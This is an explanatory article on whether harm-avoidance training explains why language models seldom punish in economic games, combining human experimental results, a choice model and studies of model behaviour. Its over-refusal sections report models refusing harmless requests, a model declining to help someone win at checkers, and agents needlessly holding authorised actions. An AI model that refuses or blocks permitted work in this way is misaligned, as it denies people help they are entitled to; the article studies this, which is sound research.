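# Does harm-avoidance training explain why language models punish little in economic games?

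## What does it mean for a language model to punish in an economic game?

Economic games are short decision problems with fixed rules and payoffs, which economists use to measure how people treat one another when money is at stake. Researchers now give the same games to language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In a typical game, the model is told that another player has 10 points to divide and has offered it 2. If the model accepts, it gets 2 points and the other player keeps 8. If it rejects, both get nothing. Some experimenters report that models seldom punish in games like this one and interpret this as reflecting the models' sense of fairness. Another explanation is that models seldom punish because they are trained to avoid harm.

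A responder who is offered 2 of 10 points and cares only about its own points should accept, since 2 is more than 0. A wish for a larger total can explain why someone gives up money to help a group, but Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, stress that it can't explain rejection, which destroys all 10 points. Economists therefore infer a social preference, meaning that the player gives some weight to what the other player gets. Capraro (2018), in *Social versus Moral preferences in the Ultimatum Game*, names two that would produce a rejection here. Inequity aversion is a wish to shrink the difference between payoffs, and spite is a wish to be better off than the other player, even if that means earning less.

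Even in people, it is hard to tell which motive is behind a rejection. Capraro cites experiments in which some of the people who rejected low offers gave nothing when they had money to divide, which looks more like spite than fairness. Aleksanyan, Allahverdyan and Bardakhchyan (2023), in *Ultimatum game*, explain rejection without fairness, as a rational way to force better offers in the long run. In their model, rejecting makes sense when the responder regrets losing the small offer less than the proposer regrets not having made a larger one. Their account and the fairness account make different predictions when the responder is rich. A rich responder can afford to lose the offer and so should hold out for more, whereas they expect a fairness-minded one to ask for less. So a rejection is good evidence that something besides the immediate payoff matters to the player, but it is rather weak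 evidence of what that is.

### Reciprocity, punishment and withholding

Positive reciprocity means answering kind or cooperative treatment with a benefit. Negative reciprocity means answering unkind or uncooperative treatment with a cost, either by punishing or by withholding a benefit. According to *Prosocial Personality Traits Differentially Predict Egalitarianism, Generosity, and Reciprocity in Economic Games*, economists often measure negative reciprocity in the responder of the 10-point game above and positive reciprocity in the second player of a trust game.

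*The nature of human altruism* (Fehr and Fischbacher, 2003) describes a simple trust game. Two players start with 10 units each, and the experimenter doubles whatever either sends to the other. If the first player sends all 10, the second has 30. A selfish second player keeps all 30, while one who sends 10 back leaves both players with 20. More than half of second players send something back, and they send more when they have received more.

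Costly punishment means giving up some of one's own payoff to lower another player's payoff. Withholding means ceasing to cooperate with a partner who defected, without using a separate punishment option. Suppose two players meet repeatedly, and in each round each can keep 10 points or send them to the other, who then receives 30. If one player keeps the points while the other sends, the wronged player can keep the points in the next round. The defector then misses out on 30 points and the wronged player saves 10, so withholding costs nothing in that round and may simply be self-protection. Costly punishment lacks this second motive, at least when the players will never meet again. People both withhold and punish at a cost. In experiments that Fehr and Fischbacher review, players who could help someone at a small cost to themselves were much less willing to help a person who had contributed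 little to a common project.

Who punishes also matters. In second-party punishment, the wronged player pays to punish. In third-party punishment, the punisher is an onlooker whose own payoff was unaffected by the wrong. Because the onlooker has no injury to avenge, third-party punishment is clearer evidence that a player cares about a norm.

### Three games and how people play them

The 10-point game is the ultimatum game. A proposer divides a sum *p* into *x* for itself and *y* for the responder. The responder then accepts (δ = 1) or rejects (δ = 0), and the players earn δ*x* and δ*y*. With *p* = 10 and *y* = 2, the responder loses 2 points by rejecting and the proposer loses 8, so each point the responder gives up removes 4 from the proposer. At an offer of 4, each point given up removes only 1.5. The responder gives up less per point removed as the offer gets worse, and a single rejection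 rate averaged over all offers combines decisions made at these different ratios.

Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze published the first ultimatum experiment in 1982. According to Falk's lecture slides, *Experimental and behavioral economics*, proposers offered 37 percent of the money on average, and 7 of 21 offered an equal split. A week later, with experienced players, the average offer fell to 32 percent and responders rejected 5 of the 21 offers. The experiment was small, but hundreds of later ones support its results. Güth and Kocher report that typical offers are 40 to 50 percent, which responders almost always accept, and that acceptance rates drop quickly towards zero once the offer falls below 20 percent. An offer of 2 out of 10 is right at that threshold, so most people could be expected to refuse it.

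In the public goods game, players decide whether to pay to punish others in a separate step after contributing. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, gave each member of a group of four 20 tokens to keep or put into a common project. Every token in the project pays 0.4 tokens to each member, regardless of who contributed it. Each member earns 32 tokens if all four contribute everything and 20 if nobody contributes, but an individual member always earns more by contributing less. After seeing what the others gave, a member can assign up to 10 deduction points to any of them. Each point costs the punisher 1 token and removes 3 from the target.

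Suppose three members contribute all 20 of their tokens and the fourth contributes nothing. The project holds 60 tokens and pays 24 to each member, so each contributor has 24 and the free-rider has 44. Two of the contributors then spend 5 tokens each on deduction points. The free-rider loses 30 tokens and ends with 14, and the two punishers end with 19 each. The third contributor, who did not punish, still has 24.

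The best-known human results come from an earlier version of this game. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) had 112 students in Zurich play ten rounds with a punishment stage and ten without. When the groups changed every round, the average contribution was 3.7 tokens out of 20 without punishment and 11.5 with it. When the groups stayed together, the averages were 7.5 and 17.0. Players were punished more the further their contributions fell below the others' average. Selfish players would never have paid to punish anyone, least of all in the last round, when the target had no later round in which to contribute more.

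Their prices differed from the 1-to-3 rule, however. Each punishment point cut the target's earnings for the round by 10 percent, and the cost rose from 1 token for one point to 30 tokens for ten. Against a free-rider with 44 tokens, the first token spent removes 4.4 tokens, but buying all ten points removes less than 1.5 per token spent. Comparing a model's punishment rate with a human one therefore requires checking that the model and the humans faced the same prices.

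Herrmann and colleagues ran the 1-to-3 version with 1,120 students in 16 cities. In Boston, players spent an average of 0.96 tokens punishing a member who had contributed 1 to 10 tokens less than they had, and 2.74 tokens punishing one who had contributed 11 to 20 less. These averages include players who spent nothing. Punishment of free-riders differed only modestly between cities, but punishment of people who had contributed as much as the punisher or more differed enormously. In some cities, players punished these cooperators as heavily as the free-riders, partly, it seems, in revenge for punishment they had received the round before. So there is no single human rate of punishment, and not all human punishment is a response to unfair treatment.

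The third-party punishment game adds an onlooker. An allocator has 100 units and may give some to a recipient who has none. The onlooker has 50 units and can spend them to punish the allocator, who again loses 3 for each unit spent. If the allocator gives 10, the allocator has 90, the recipient 10 and the onlooker 50. If the onlooker then spends 10, the allocator drops to 60 and the onlooker to 40, while the recipient still has 10. The punishment leaves both the allocator and the onlooker with less, and nobody gains.

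Fehr and Fischbacher, who designed this game, report slightly different figures for how many onlookers punished transfers below 50. Their 2003 review gives 55 percent. The full account, *Third-party punishment and social norms* (Fehr and Fischbacher, 2004), gives almost two-thirds in the abstract and roughly 60 percent in the text. Onlookers who saw an allocator give nothing spent 14 units on average, which cost the allocator 42. In a companion experiment where recipients themselves could punish, they added about 4.5 deduction points for every 10 units by which a transfer fell short of an even split, compared with about 2 for onlookers. Giving less therefore increased an allocator's earnings when only an onlooker could punish, but not when the recipient could.

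### How experimenters put a game to a model

To have a model play an economic game, the experimenter writes a prompt that states the rules, the payoffs and what the other player did, and ends with a set of options, such as "accept" or "reject", or a number of deduction points from 0 to 10. The model replies in text, and a short program searches the reply for one of the options and records the choice. The model picks each word at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different replies. The experimenter therefore sends the prompt many times and reports the share of replies in which the model punishes.

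That share differs somewhat from a share of people, because two hundred replies from one model resemble one person answering the same question two hundred times with no memory of the earlier answers. Some replies contain no choice, because the model refuses to play or discusses the dilemma without settling it. How the experimenter treats these replies can change the result. If 100 replies contain 10 rejections, 70 acceptances and 20 that the program cannot read, the rejection rate is 12.5 percent when the experimenter drops the unreadable replies and 10 percent when they count as not punishing. If the 20 were mostly refusals to do something unkind, neither rate would show the most interesting part of the data.

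A prompt also has to specify conditions that a laboratory builds into its set-up. Fehr and Fischbacher's 2003 review includes an ultimatum experiment over 10 units in which responders named the smallest offer they would take. The average was about 3 when nobody would learn of their choices. It rose above 4 when future proposers could see their record, since a reputation for toughness brings better offers. If a prompt doesn't specify whether the game repeats, it is unclear whether the model has that incentive. The people in these experiments also played for real money, whereas a model's points usually exist only in the prompt, so the cost of punishing is only described to it.

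Some researchers replace the bare numbers with stories. In *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023) used paid writers and a language model to create games about friends, kingdoms and rival companies. They had trouble keeping the rules intact. Human raters accepted only 29 percent of the machine-written stories for the ultimatum game and a related game in which offers can't be rejected. The researchers also found it very difficult to invent a plausible reason why a rejected proposer should lose money, so in their ultimatum game the proposer keeps its share even if the offer is rejected. A model that rejects an offer in this version lowers only its own payoff. Rejection may express injured pride, but it isn't costly punishment, and its frequency should be reported separately from the rejection rates found by Güth and his successors.

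Experimenters who work with people have long taken care over what they call the option to punish. Fehr and Gächter framed their experiment in neutral terms, and Fehr and Fischbacher kept the words "punish" and "sanction" out of the instructions for their third-party game, where participants assigned "deduction points" instead. A prompt that offers a model the option "punish" is therefore not a faithful copy of these experiments, even if every number in it is right.

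### Post-training and harm-avoidance training

The name of an option could matter more for a model than for a person because of how developers make an assistant. They first train a base model to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. A base model continues a prompt but does not reliably answer it. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually starting with examples of good replies and then using reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces replies, people or other models score them, and the training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Harm-avoidance training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to refuse or avoid harmful content and acts. It shifts the probabilities of replies rather than inserting a rule that one could look up, and it may do so even in situations the developers never had in mind, which may well include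 economic games.

The usual formula for the aim dates from 2021, when Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, proposed that an assistant should be "helpful, honest, and harmless". In 2022 Yuntao Bai and colleagues, also at Anthropic, trained models to be helpful and harmless. Crowdworkers compared pairs of replies, judging helpfulness in some conversations and harmfulness in others, where they tried to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers used these comparisons to train a second model to score replies. The two aims conflicted, and models trained too heavily for harmlessness became evasive. Developers now also write down at length what they want. Under the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, a few things are absolutely prohibited, and otherwise Claude should weigh how likely and how severe a harm is against the benefits of helping,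 counting needless caution as a drawback. The constitution also treats harm that the model causes directly as generally worse than harm that other people go on to cause with its help, and a model that takes three tokens from a free-rider causes direct harm, though very little.

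## How could training against harm lower punishment without any view on fairness?

Suppose a model punishes unfair partners in 14 of 100 replies. Harm-avoidance training could have produced that rate by making the model avoid a certain word or kind of act, even if the model gives considerable weight to unfair treatment. The rate could also have causes unrelated to harm.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) includes a game in which two players start with 100 points and each decides whether to give 50 to the other, who receives double. If the model gives 50 and its partner gives nothing, the model has 50 points and the partner has 200. The model can then do nothing, or give up 6 points to remove 30 from the partner, which leaves the model with 44 and the partner with 170. The option reads "Remove 30 points from the counterpart" in the original prompt, but another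 experimenter might write "Punish the counterpart".

### Five explanations of a low punishment rate

According to the word-trigger explanation, training a model to refuse requests for help with hurting people also makes it more likely to refuse or evade when it sees words common in those requests, perhaps "punish" or "retaliate". When a prompt offers the option "Punish the counterpart", the word makes the model less likely to choose it. The model does nothing instead, and the experimenter's program records that it did not punish.

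According to the act-aversion explanation, the model has learned to avoid making anyone worse off, and it applies this to points in a game as well as to people's welfare. Taking 30 points from the partner makes the partner worse off whatever the option is called, so the model would avoid "Remove 30 points" as much as "Punish". This aversion may count as a social preference, but it isn't a view on fairness, because it applies equally to selfish and generous partners.

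If the fairness explanation is right, the information in the prompt that its partner kept everything hardly changes what the model does. This indifference may come from the base model's training text or from post-training. The model would lose 6 points by punishing and gain nothing, so it does not punish.

In the self-interest explanation, unfair treatment makes the model more inclined to punish, but the loss of 6 points outweighs this. A prompt telling the model to earn as much as it can would have this effect, and the model's knowledge of economics might too. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had models divide a sum with a player who could not make them worse off by objecting. Google's Gemma 3 consistently offered nothing or almost nothing, and justified this as "rational self-interest". The researchers warn that a model which recognises a textbook game may answer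 like an economics student reproducing the standard solution.

Faulty recording happens after the model has replied. Suppose the model chooses to punish in 40 of 100 replies, but in 26 of them it adds so many warnings and alternatives that the program can't find the choice. If the experimenter counts those 26 as not punishing, the recorded rate is 14 percent. Counting rules produced a gap of this kind in *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of how models respond to biology research prompts. The same replies give a refusal rate of 30.2 percent, or 47.3 percent if unresponsive replies and partial answers count as refusals.

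Several of these causes can operate at once. For example, harm-avoidance training could make a model punish less and hedge more when it does punish, so the program misses some of the remaining punishment.

### A simple choice model

Economists describe motives like these with a utility function, a formula that scores each outcome for a player. A well-known one for fairness, which Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999, starts with the player's own payoff *x* and subtracts penalties for inequality. If the other player gets *y*, the formula is

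*U* = *x* − *A* × max(*y* − *x*, 0) − *B* × max(*x* − *y*, 0)

where *A* is the player's dislike of being behind and *B* the dislike of being ahead. In the example, doing nothing scores 50 − 150*A* and punishing scores 44 − 126*A*. Punishing scores higher if *A* is above 0.25.

This formula contains only payoffs, so it gives the same answer whatever the options are called, but people's choices can change with the wording. Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022), in *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences*, describe an experiment in which responders turned down ultimatum offers more often when the option read "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when it read "reducing the proposer's payoff". The available options also affect what people choose. In another experiment they review, about 70 percent of people who could give money to a stranger gave some. When the experimenter added an option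 to take a dollar from the stranger, giving nothing became the most common choice, although only 20 percent took the dollar. *Language-based game theory in the age of artificial intelligence* (2024) therefore argues that a utility function must account for the words that describe the actions.

A formula for punishment can include the words and the act as separate terms. Let *V* be the net value of punishing compared with doing nothing:

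*V* = −*kc* + *fu* − *ah* − *bw*

- *c* is the number of points that punishing costs the model, and *k* is the weight on each of those points.
- *u* is the unfairness, measured here as the number of points the partner failed to give, and *f* is the weight on each of those points.
- *h* is the number of points the model actively takes from the partner, and *a* is the penalty for each one.
- *w* is 1 if the option's name contains a loaded word and 0 if it doesn't, and *b* is the penalty for such a word.

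None of the weights is negative. A logistic function then turns *V* into the probability *P* that the model punishes:

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*V*))

exp(−*V*) is the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power −*V*. The model punishes 14 percent of the time when *V* is −1.8, half the time when *V* is 0, and 77 percent of the time when *V* is 1.2. Harm-avoidance training could reduce punishment by raising *a* or *b* without changing *f*, the weight on fairness.

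Suppose two models both have *k* = 0.3, so that the 6 points contribute −1.8 to *V*. Model A is indifferent to fairness and has no aversion to the word or the act, so *f*, *a* and *b* are all 0. Model B also has *a* = 0, but its *f* of 0.06 adds 3 for the 50 points that the partner kept, and its *b* of 3 subtracts 3 if the option contains the word "punish". When the option reads "Punish the counterpart", both models have *V* = −1.8 and punish 14 percent of the time. When it reads "Remove 30 points", Model A still punishes 14 percent of the time, but Model B loses the word penalty and punishes 77 percent of the time. An experimenter who had used only the word "punish" would have concluded that the two models were equally indifferent to unfair treatment.

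Cook and colleagues used the same kind of probability function, with Fehr and Schmidt's penalties inside it, to describe how open-weight models (models that anyone can download) divide money. Most of the models they could fit avoided unequal splits more strongly than people typically do. Such a result is not a reliable guide to *f*, because dividing money and punishing are different behaviours. In a large study of people that Capraro and colleagues cite, altruism, punishment and inequity aversion were virtually unrelated. The weights may also depend on the prompt. Some models that Cook and colleagues tested recommended offering almost nothing when advising the player who divides the money, but offered about half when they were that player.

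### What each explanation predicts

The table applies the formula to five changes in the experiment. The word-trigger row shows Model B, and the fairness row shows Model A. The act-averse model has Model B's weights except that *b* is 0 and *a* is 0.1, so taking 30 points subtracts 3. The self-interested model has *f* = 0.06 and no aversions, but its *k* is 0.8, so the cost subtracts 4.8. The last row shows the model that really punishes 40 percent of the time. Every row starts from a recorded rate of 14 percent with the word "punish" in the prompt.

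| Explanation | Neutral word for the option | New form of choice, same final payoffs | Cost falls to zero | Unfairness doubles | No harm-avoidance training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word trigger | 77% | 14% if the word stays, 77% if it goes | 50% | 77% | 77% |
| Act aversion | 14% | 77% | 50% | 77% | 77% |
| Fairness | 14% | 14% | 50% | 14% | 14% |
| Self-interest | 14% | 14% | 95% | 77% | 14% |
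| Faulty recording | Up to 40%, if the replies become readable | Up to 40%, if the replies become readable | Rises less than the true rate | Rises less than the true rate | Unclear: fewer refusals but less orderly replies |

The new form could offer a choice between two final divisions, 44 for the model and 170 for the partner, or 50 and 200. The model then takes nothing from anyone, so *h* is 0. But the new form usually removes the word "punish" along with the act, so a higher punishment rate would fit both the word trigger and act aversion. To distinguish the two, an experimenter also needs to test the old form with a neutral word in place of "punish".

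Removing the cost of punishing is a less useful test than it seems. *Outraged AI*, a 2025 study, has a suitable design, in which an onlooker could wipe out the payoff of a player who had divided 30 points, at a cost that varied randomly from 0 to 9 points. When the cost is 0, self-interest no longer explains why a model doesn't punish. But a model indifferent to fairness then has no reason to choose either option, so something trivial, like the order of the options, may decide. The 50 percent in the first two rows arises differently, because the weight on unfairness and the penalty happen to cancel out. With a larger penalty, the rate would stay below half even when punishing is free.

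The size of the penalties also affects what the test with greater unfairness can show. If the model punishes more often as the partner behaves worse, it gives some weight to unfairness. If it doesn't, it may be indifferent to unfairness, or its penalty may be too large for any realistic unfairness to outweigh. With *b* = 20, Model B would almost never punish in either condition.

The table assumes that each change affects only one term of the formula, which is optimistic. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) compares four names for a sanction: "deduction", "fee", "points" and "punishment". "Fee" avoids the alarming word "punishment", but it may also suggest a routine charge rather than a response to bad behaviour, and so change *f*. The last column has similar problems, because post-training may change the weight on fairness as well as the aversion to harm, and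 models without post-training reply differently in general. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) points out that base models don't reliably use the standard phrases of refusal, so a program that searches for those phrases will miss some of their refusals.

### Do models react to alarming words?

A word trigger is plausible because models often refuse harmless requests that merely resemble harmful ones, which researchers call over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program. Training a model to refuse harmful requests more reliably may also make it refuse more questions like this one.

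*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic test. It contains 250 safe questions, such as how to kill weeds or build a weapon in the game Minecraft, that share vocabulary with unsafe ones. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38 percent of them and partly refused another 21.6 percent. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4 percent, mostly questions about the private details of fictional characters. The researchers blamed the refusals on "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to certain words or phrases. Llama 2 also refused to help someone beat their partner in a game of checkers, on the grounds that promoting strategies for beating a person is unethical. That refusal looks more like act aversion than lexical overfitting.

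Standing instructions also contributed to the refusals. Llama 2 fully refused 38 percent of the time with the instructions Meta originally supplied, and 14 percent without them. An experimenter who adds cautious instructions before an economic game could therefore lower punishment even if the model's training would not.

Current models rarely refuse the harmless questions in XSTest, an older test. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran six commercial models through several collections of harmless prompts. The models refused 0.4 to 2.8 percent of the XSTest questions, but they refused 6.2 to 32.8 percent of OR-Bench-Hard and 15.2 to 45.2 percent of FalseReject, which are harder collections. Developers report progress, and Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics. But in *RefusalBench*,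 three models refused more than half of the prompts written as legitimate biology research requests. The topic may explain much of this, because a question about a dangerous virus is sensitive however it is worded.

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, found that a single word can affect whether a model refuses a harmless prompt, though the effect is often modest. They took harmless prompts that eight models tended to refuse and replaced the word that contributed most to the refusal with a milder synonym. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model, whereas replacing an unimportant word changed them by at most 2 points. Some of the synonyms altered the request, though. A separate model judged only 61 percent of the edited prompts to be the same request as the original, and among those the drop was 2 to 16 points.

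How strongly a word pushes a model towards refusal depends on the rest of the prompt. Zhang and colleagues ranked about 71,600 words by how far each moved one small model's internal state towards refusal when placed at the end of a prompt. In prompts the model already tended to refuse, "shoot" ranked higher than 91 percent of the words and "bomb" higher than 97 percent, but in ordinary harmless prompts those figures fell to 25 and 70 percent. The words with the strongest effect in harmless prompts were mostly sexual terms and slurs. A game about points is closer to an ordinary harmless prompt, and "punish" is milder than "shoot", so "punish" would probably cause few refusals there.

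These experiments don't show that safety training creates the sensitivity, as the researchers acknowledge, and none of their models has more than 27 billion parameters. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) did study the training. Xue, Qi and colleagues had a language model remove the harmful part of harmful requests, so that a request for breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became one for opening a filing cabinet and retrieving documents legally. A version of Llama 3 without safeguards refused 3.6 percent of these harmless versions. After it was trained to refuse the original harmful requests, it refused all the harmless versions. When ordinary requests with helpful answers were given 80 percent of the weight in training, it still refused 71 percent.

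The refusals also spread to unrelated tasks. In one comparison, the trained model refused 96 percent of a set of school mathematics problems, none of which it had refused before. This fell to 1 percent when Xue and colleagues replaced the ordinary requests with 248 harmless ones that resembled the harmful requests. Developers can evidently prevent most of these unwanted refusals, and commercial models do answer mathematics problems. But in the experiment, refusal became attached to harmless phrases that happened to accompany harmful ones, and rewording controls might not remove such phrases. If a model had learned to refuse requests for revenge on a colleague who took all the credit, the complaint about unfair treatment might discourage punishment too, and renaming the punishment option would leave that complaint in the prompt.

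### Refusing a request and choosing an option

Over-refusal research is only partly relevant, because refusing a request differs from choosing an option in a game. A model that won't explain how to kill a computer process has failed to do what the user asked, whereas a model in an economic game does what the experimenter asked whether it punishes or not. The word "punish" is in the prompt either way. If the word made the model refuse to play, its answer would go unparsed. The word can lower the punishment rate among readable answers only by making "punish" less likely relative to "do nothing". Zhang and colleagues measured the model's state just before its reply began and showed that pushing this state in a certain direction produces more refusals, but the same push may not favour "do nothing" over "punish".

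*SteerBench-Work* (Serdar and Mertayak, 2026) comes closer to a game, since its models had to choose between two permitted answers. Each model saw an action that an AI agent was about to take at work, with the evidence for and against it, and decided whether to let it proceed or hold it for review. Across 30 model set-ups, the models wrongly held 28.1 percent of the authorised actions and wrongly allowed 1.0 percent of the unsafe ones. In one case, 24 of the 30 set-ups held a debt notice for 2,840 Australian dollars, even though signed checks had confirmed the legal basis, the person's records and the procedure. The case resembled a well-known scandal over unlawful debt notices, and the models seem to have given that resemblance more weight than the evidence.

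This shows that surface features can push a model towards the option that looks harmless, even when it has no need to refuse anything. The size of this effect is less certain, because the error rate for authorised actions ranged from 19.4 to 41.1 percent when the researchers excluded some results or used other people's judgements of the right answer. Holding an action also lets someone else approve it later, whereas a player who declines to punish usually has no such reviewer, so caution is a weaker reason for doing nothing in a game.

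Names can influence choices within games. Ong (2026), in *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models*, gave two older models, GPT-4o and Mistral-Nemo, a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to "cooperate" or "defect" and receive prison sentences that depend on both choices. When Ong swapped the consequences of the two options, both models still chose "cooperate" in the first round of every run. When the options were also renamed X and Y and the sentences became losses of money, the models responded to the swap, and in 70 to 100 percent of runs they chose the option that had replaced "defect". In their written reasoning, the models recalled that starting with cooperation is a good strategy in this famous game and applied the advice without checking the payoffs, so harm avoidance is not the obvious reason for their choices. A model's avoidance of an option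 called "punish" could likewise come from what it has read about games, with no contribution from harm-avoidance training.

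## Do language models in fact punish rarely?

These explanations are needed only if models do punish rarely, and experiments have given conflicting results. OpenAI's GPT-4o hardly ever punished in a seven-player public goods game. It punished in 13 of 100 trials of a game with one partner, and in 98 of 100 trials of a third game, in which it was an onlooker. Five studies from 2025 and 2026 together tested more than 25 models, all from 2025 or earlier. Some models never punished and others always did. Much of the variation comes from what the other players had done and how the researchers counted punishment, so a low figure doesn't necessarily mean that a model was reluctant to punish.

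### Was there anything to punish?

Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. At the start of each round, every agent joined one of two groups. Each agent could contribute up to 20 tokens to its group's project, and the researchers multiplied the total by 1.6 and divided it equally among the group's members. Only one group allowed rewards and punishments. After contributing, each of its members received another 20 tokens, which it could keep or spend on rewarding or punishing other members. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on a punishment took 3 from the target.

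In the human experiment on which this design is based, published by Özgür Gürerk and colleagues in 2006, people gave 1.66 punishments for every reward. The nine model set-ups gave between 0.00 and 0.88 punishments per reward. GPT-4o had the lowest ratio, followed by DeepSeek-V3 at 0.05 and Meta's Llama 3.3 at 0.06. The researchers conclude that all the models strongly preferred rewards, and they question whether the models understand deterrence.

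But a model that rewards freely will have a low ratio of punishments to rewards even if it punishes everyone who deserves it. Each punishment token also takes three tokens from the player who receives it, while a reward token adds only one. Assuming the published ratio counts tokens, any model with a ratio above one third took more from other players than it gave them. Four of the nine set-ups did so: GPT-4o-mini (0.50), o1-mini (0.60), and o3-mini at its medium and high settings (0.71 and 0.88).

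GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 are still far below that line, but they had hardly anyone to punish. In their groups and GPT-4o-mini's, no agent ever contributed 5 tokens or fewer, which is the researchers' threshold for free-riding. The human ratio is an average over the whole experiment, including the early rounds before free-riding had died out.

This difference alone could produce very different ratios. Suppose that each of seven players gives one punishment token to every other player who free-rides and one reward token to every other player who contributes in full. In a group with four free-riders and three full contributors, the players hand out 24 punishments and 18 rewards, a ratio of 1.33. If all seven contribute in full, the ratio is 0. The players follow the same rule in both groups, but an experimenter who saw only the ratios might conclude that the first group believed in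 deterrence and the second did not.

The GPT-4o groups had no free-riders, but some agents may still have contributed little enough to be punished. Contributions averaged 13.7 tokens; 53 percent were 15 or more, and the rest were between 6 and 14. In experiments by Herrmann and colleagues, Boston students spent about 1 token on punishing someone who had contributed 1 to 10 tokens less than they had. If GPT-4o agents contributed different amounts in the same round, a player who punished like those students would have found some targets. GPT-4o's ratio of 0.00 is therefore some evidence of leniency towards moderate shortfalls, but it is weaker evidence if the agents in each round contributed the same amount, such as 12 in one round and 15 in the next.

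The results for o3-mini also show that lack of opportunity can't be the whole explanation. At the medium setting it had no free-riders, always joined the group with punishment, and contributed 11 tokens on average, yet its ratio was 0.71. The ratio doesn't show whether it punished small shortfalls or players who had done nothing wrong.

OpenAI's o1-preview is the reverse case. Half of its contributions were free-riding, but its ratio was only 0.08. This is weak evidence of reluctance to punish, because the model joined the group with punishment only 48 percent of the time, and free-riders in the other group could not be punished. The figures also come from a single run, because the model was expensive.

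The agents' stated reasons suggest that fear of retaliation also held them back. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the agents' explanations for their punishments and rewards into 15 categories. Among the cooperative models, fear of retaliation appeared in 31 percent of the explanations, even though every agent received a new number each round, which made it hard to take revenge on a particular player. Moral considerations appeared in 35 percent. None of the categories covers reluctance to hurt another player, so the classification could not have detected act aversion even if the agents had stated it plainly. Such explanations would have been counted under moral considerations or not at all. A model's stated reason also may not be what produced its choice.

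In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) ran a public goods game with the same group size, endowment and 1-to-3 price of punishment as Herrmann and colleagues used. Four copies of a model played ten rounds, with no reward option. The models were open-weight and small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. The median model bought punishment in 97 percent of its runs.

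A run counts toward that percentage if one agent punishes even once, so the percentage can be high even when punishment is rare. With four agents, three possible targets each and ten rounds, a run contains 120 opportunities to punish. If agents took each opportunity independently with a probability of 3 percent, about 97 percent of runs would contain at least one punishment.

The amounts the agents spent are more informative, and they show that these models did not punish rarely. The median was 2.5 points per agent per round, which removed 7.5 points from other players. The average agent in such a group therefore lost 10 points each round, 2.5 spent on punishing others and 7.5 taken by others' punishment. Since full cooperation earns each player only 12 points more than no cooperation, punishment on this scale would destroy most of the benefit of cooperating.

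Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B did not punish in any run. When there was no punishment option, Qwen3-8B agents contributed everything in both the first and last rounds, and Qwen3-14B agents contributed exactly half on average in both. If agents behaved as uniformly when they could punish, none contributed less than the others, so there was nothing to punish. But the smaller Qwen3-4B also contributed everything in the version without punishment, and it still punished when it could. Like o3-mini, it seems to have punished without much provocation.

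Frequent punishment is therefore not necessarily a response to free-riding. In Fehr and Gächter's Zurich experiments, the option to punish raised contributions. In Bin Tareaf's experiment, it lowered final-round contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison. Models that spent more on punishment also tended to show larger falls in contributions, with a rank correlation of −0.84. Badly aimed punishment may have discouraged contributions, or falling contributions may have provoked punishment. In either case, a high punishment rate is weak evidence of reciprocity unless we also know whom the players punished.

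### Victims and onlookers

The experimenter can ensure that a model has an opportunity to punish by deciding what the other player has done. In both punishment games of *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, the other player commits one offence in every trial, and the model chooses once between removing 30 points and doing nothing. Each model played each game 100 times. The version published at EMNLP, a language-technology conference, reports the same counts as an earlier version for eight models and adds Alibaba's Qwen3-30B with and without extended reasoning.

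In the second-party game, the model gives 50 points and its partner gives nothing. GPT-4o punished in 13 trials and OpenAI's o1 in 4. The other eight models punished in 57 to 100 trials, with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash at 100 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 92. OpenAI's models seldom punished and Google's nearly always did, so whether language models appear to punish rarely depends on which company's models a researcher tests.

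In the third-party game, the model and players B and C each begin with 100 points. The model sees B take points from C, which leaves B with 30 more and C with 50 fewer. It can then spend 6 points to remove 30 from B. GPT-4o did so in 98 of 100 trials and Gemini 2.0 Flash again in all 100. The lowest count was 59, for both o1 and Qwen3-30B with extended reasoning.

GPT-4o's punishment rate thus rose by 85 percentage points between two games in which punishing cost the same and the option was almost identical, "Remove 30 points from" followed by a label for the offender. One notable difference in wording is that the second-party prompt places this option in a "Penalty phase", while the third-party prompt has no such heading. If the word "penalty" made GPT-4o avoid the option, that would strongly support the word-trigger explanation.

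But the prompts differ in several other ways that could matter as much. The offender in the second-party game only fails to give, while the offender in the third-party game, B, takes points and destroys 20 in the process. A 30-point penalty removes exactly what B gained and leaves B with the original 100, but the selfish partner in the second-party game still has 170 after the same penalty. The model has 50 points from which to pay the fee of 6 in the second-party game, compared with 100 in the third-party game. Both players in the second-party game can also penalize each other, so the partner could be removing 30 points from the model at the same time.

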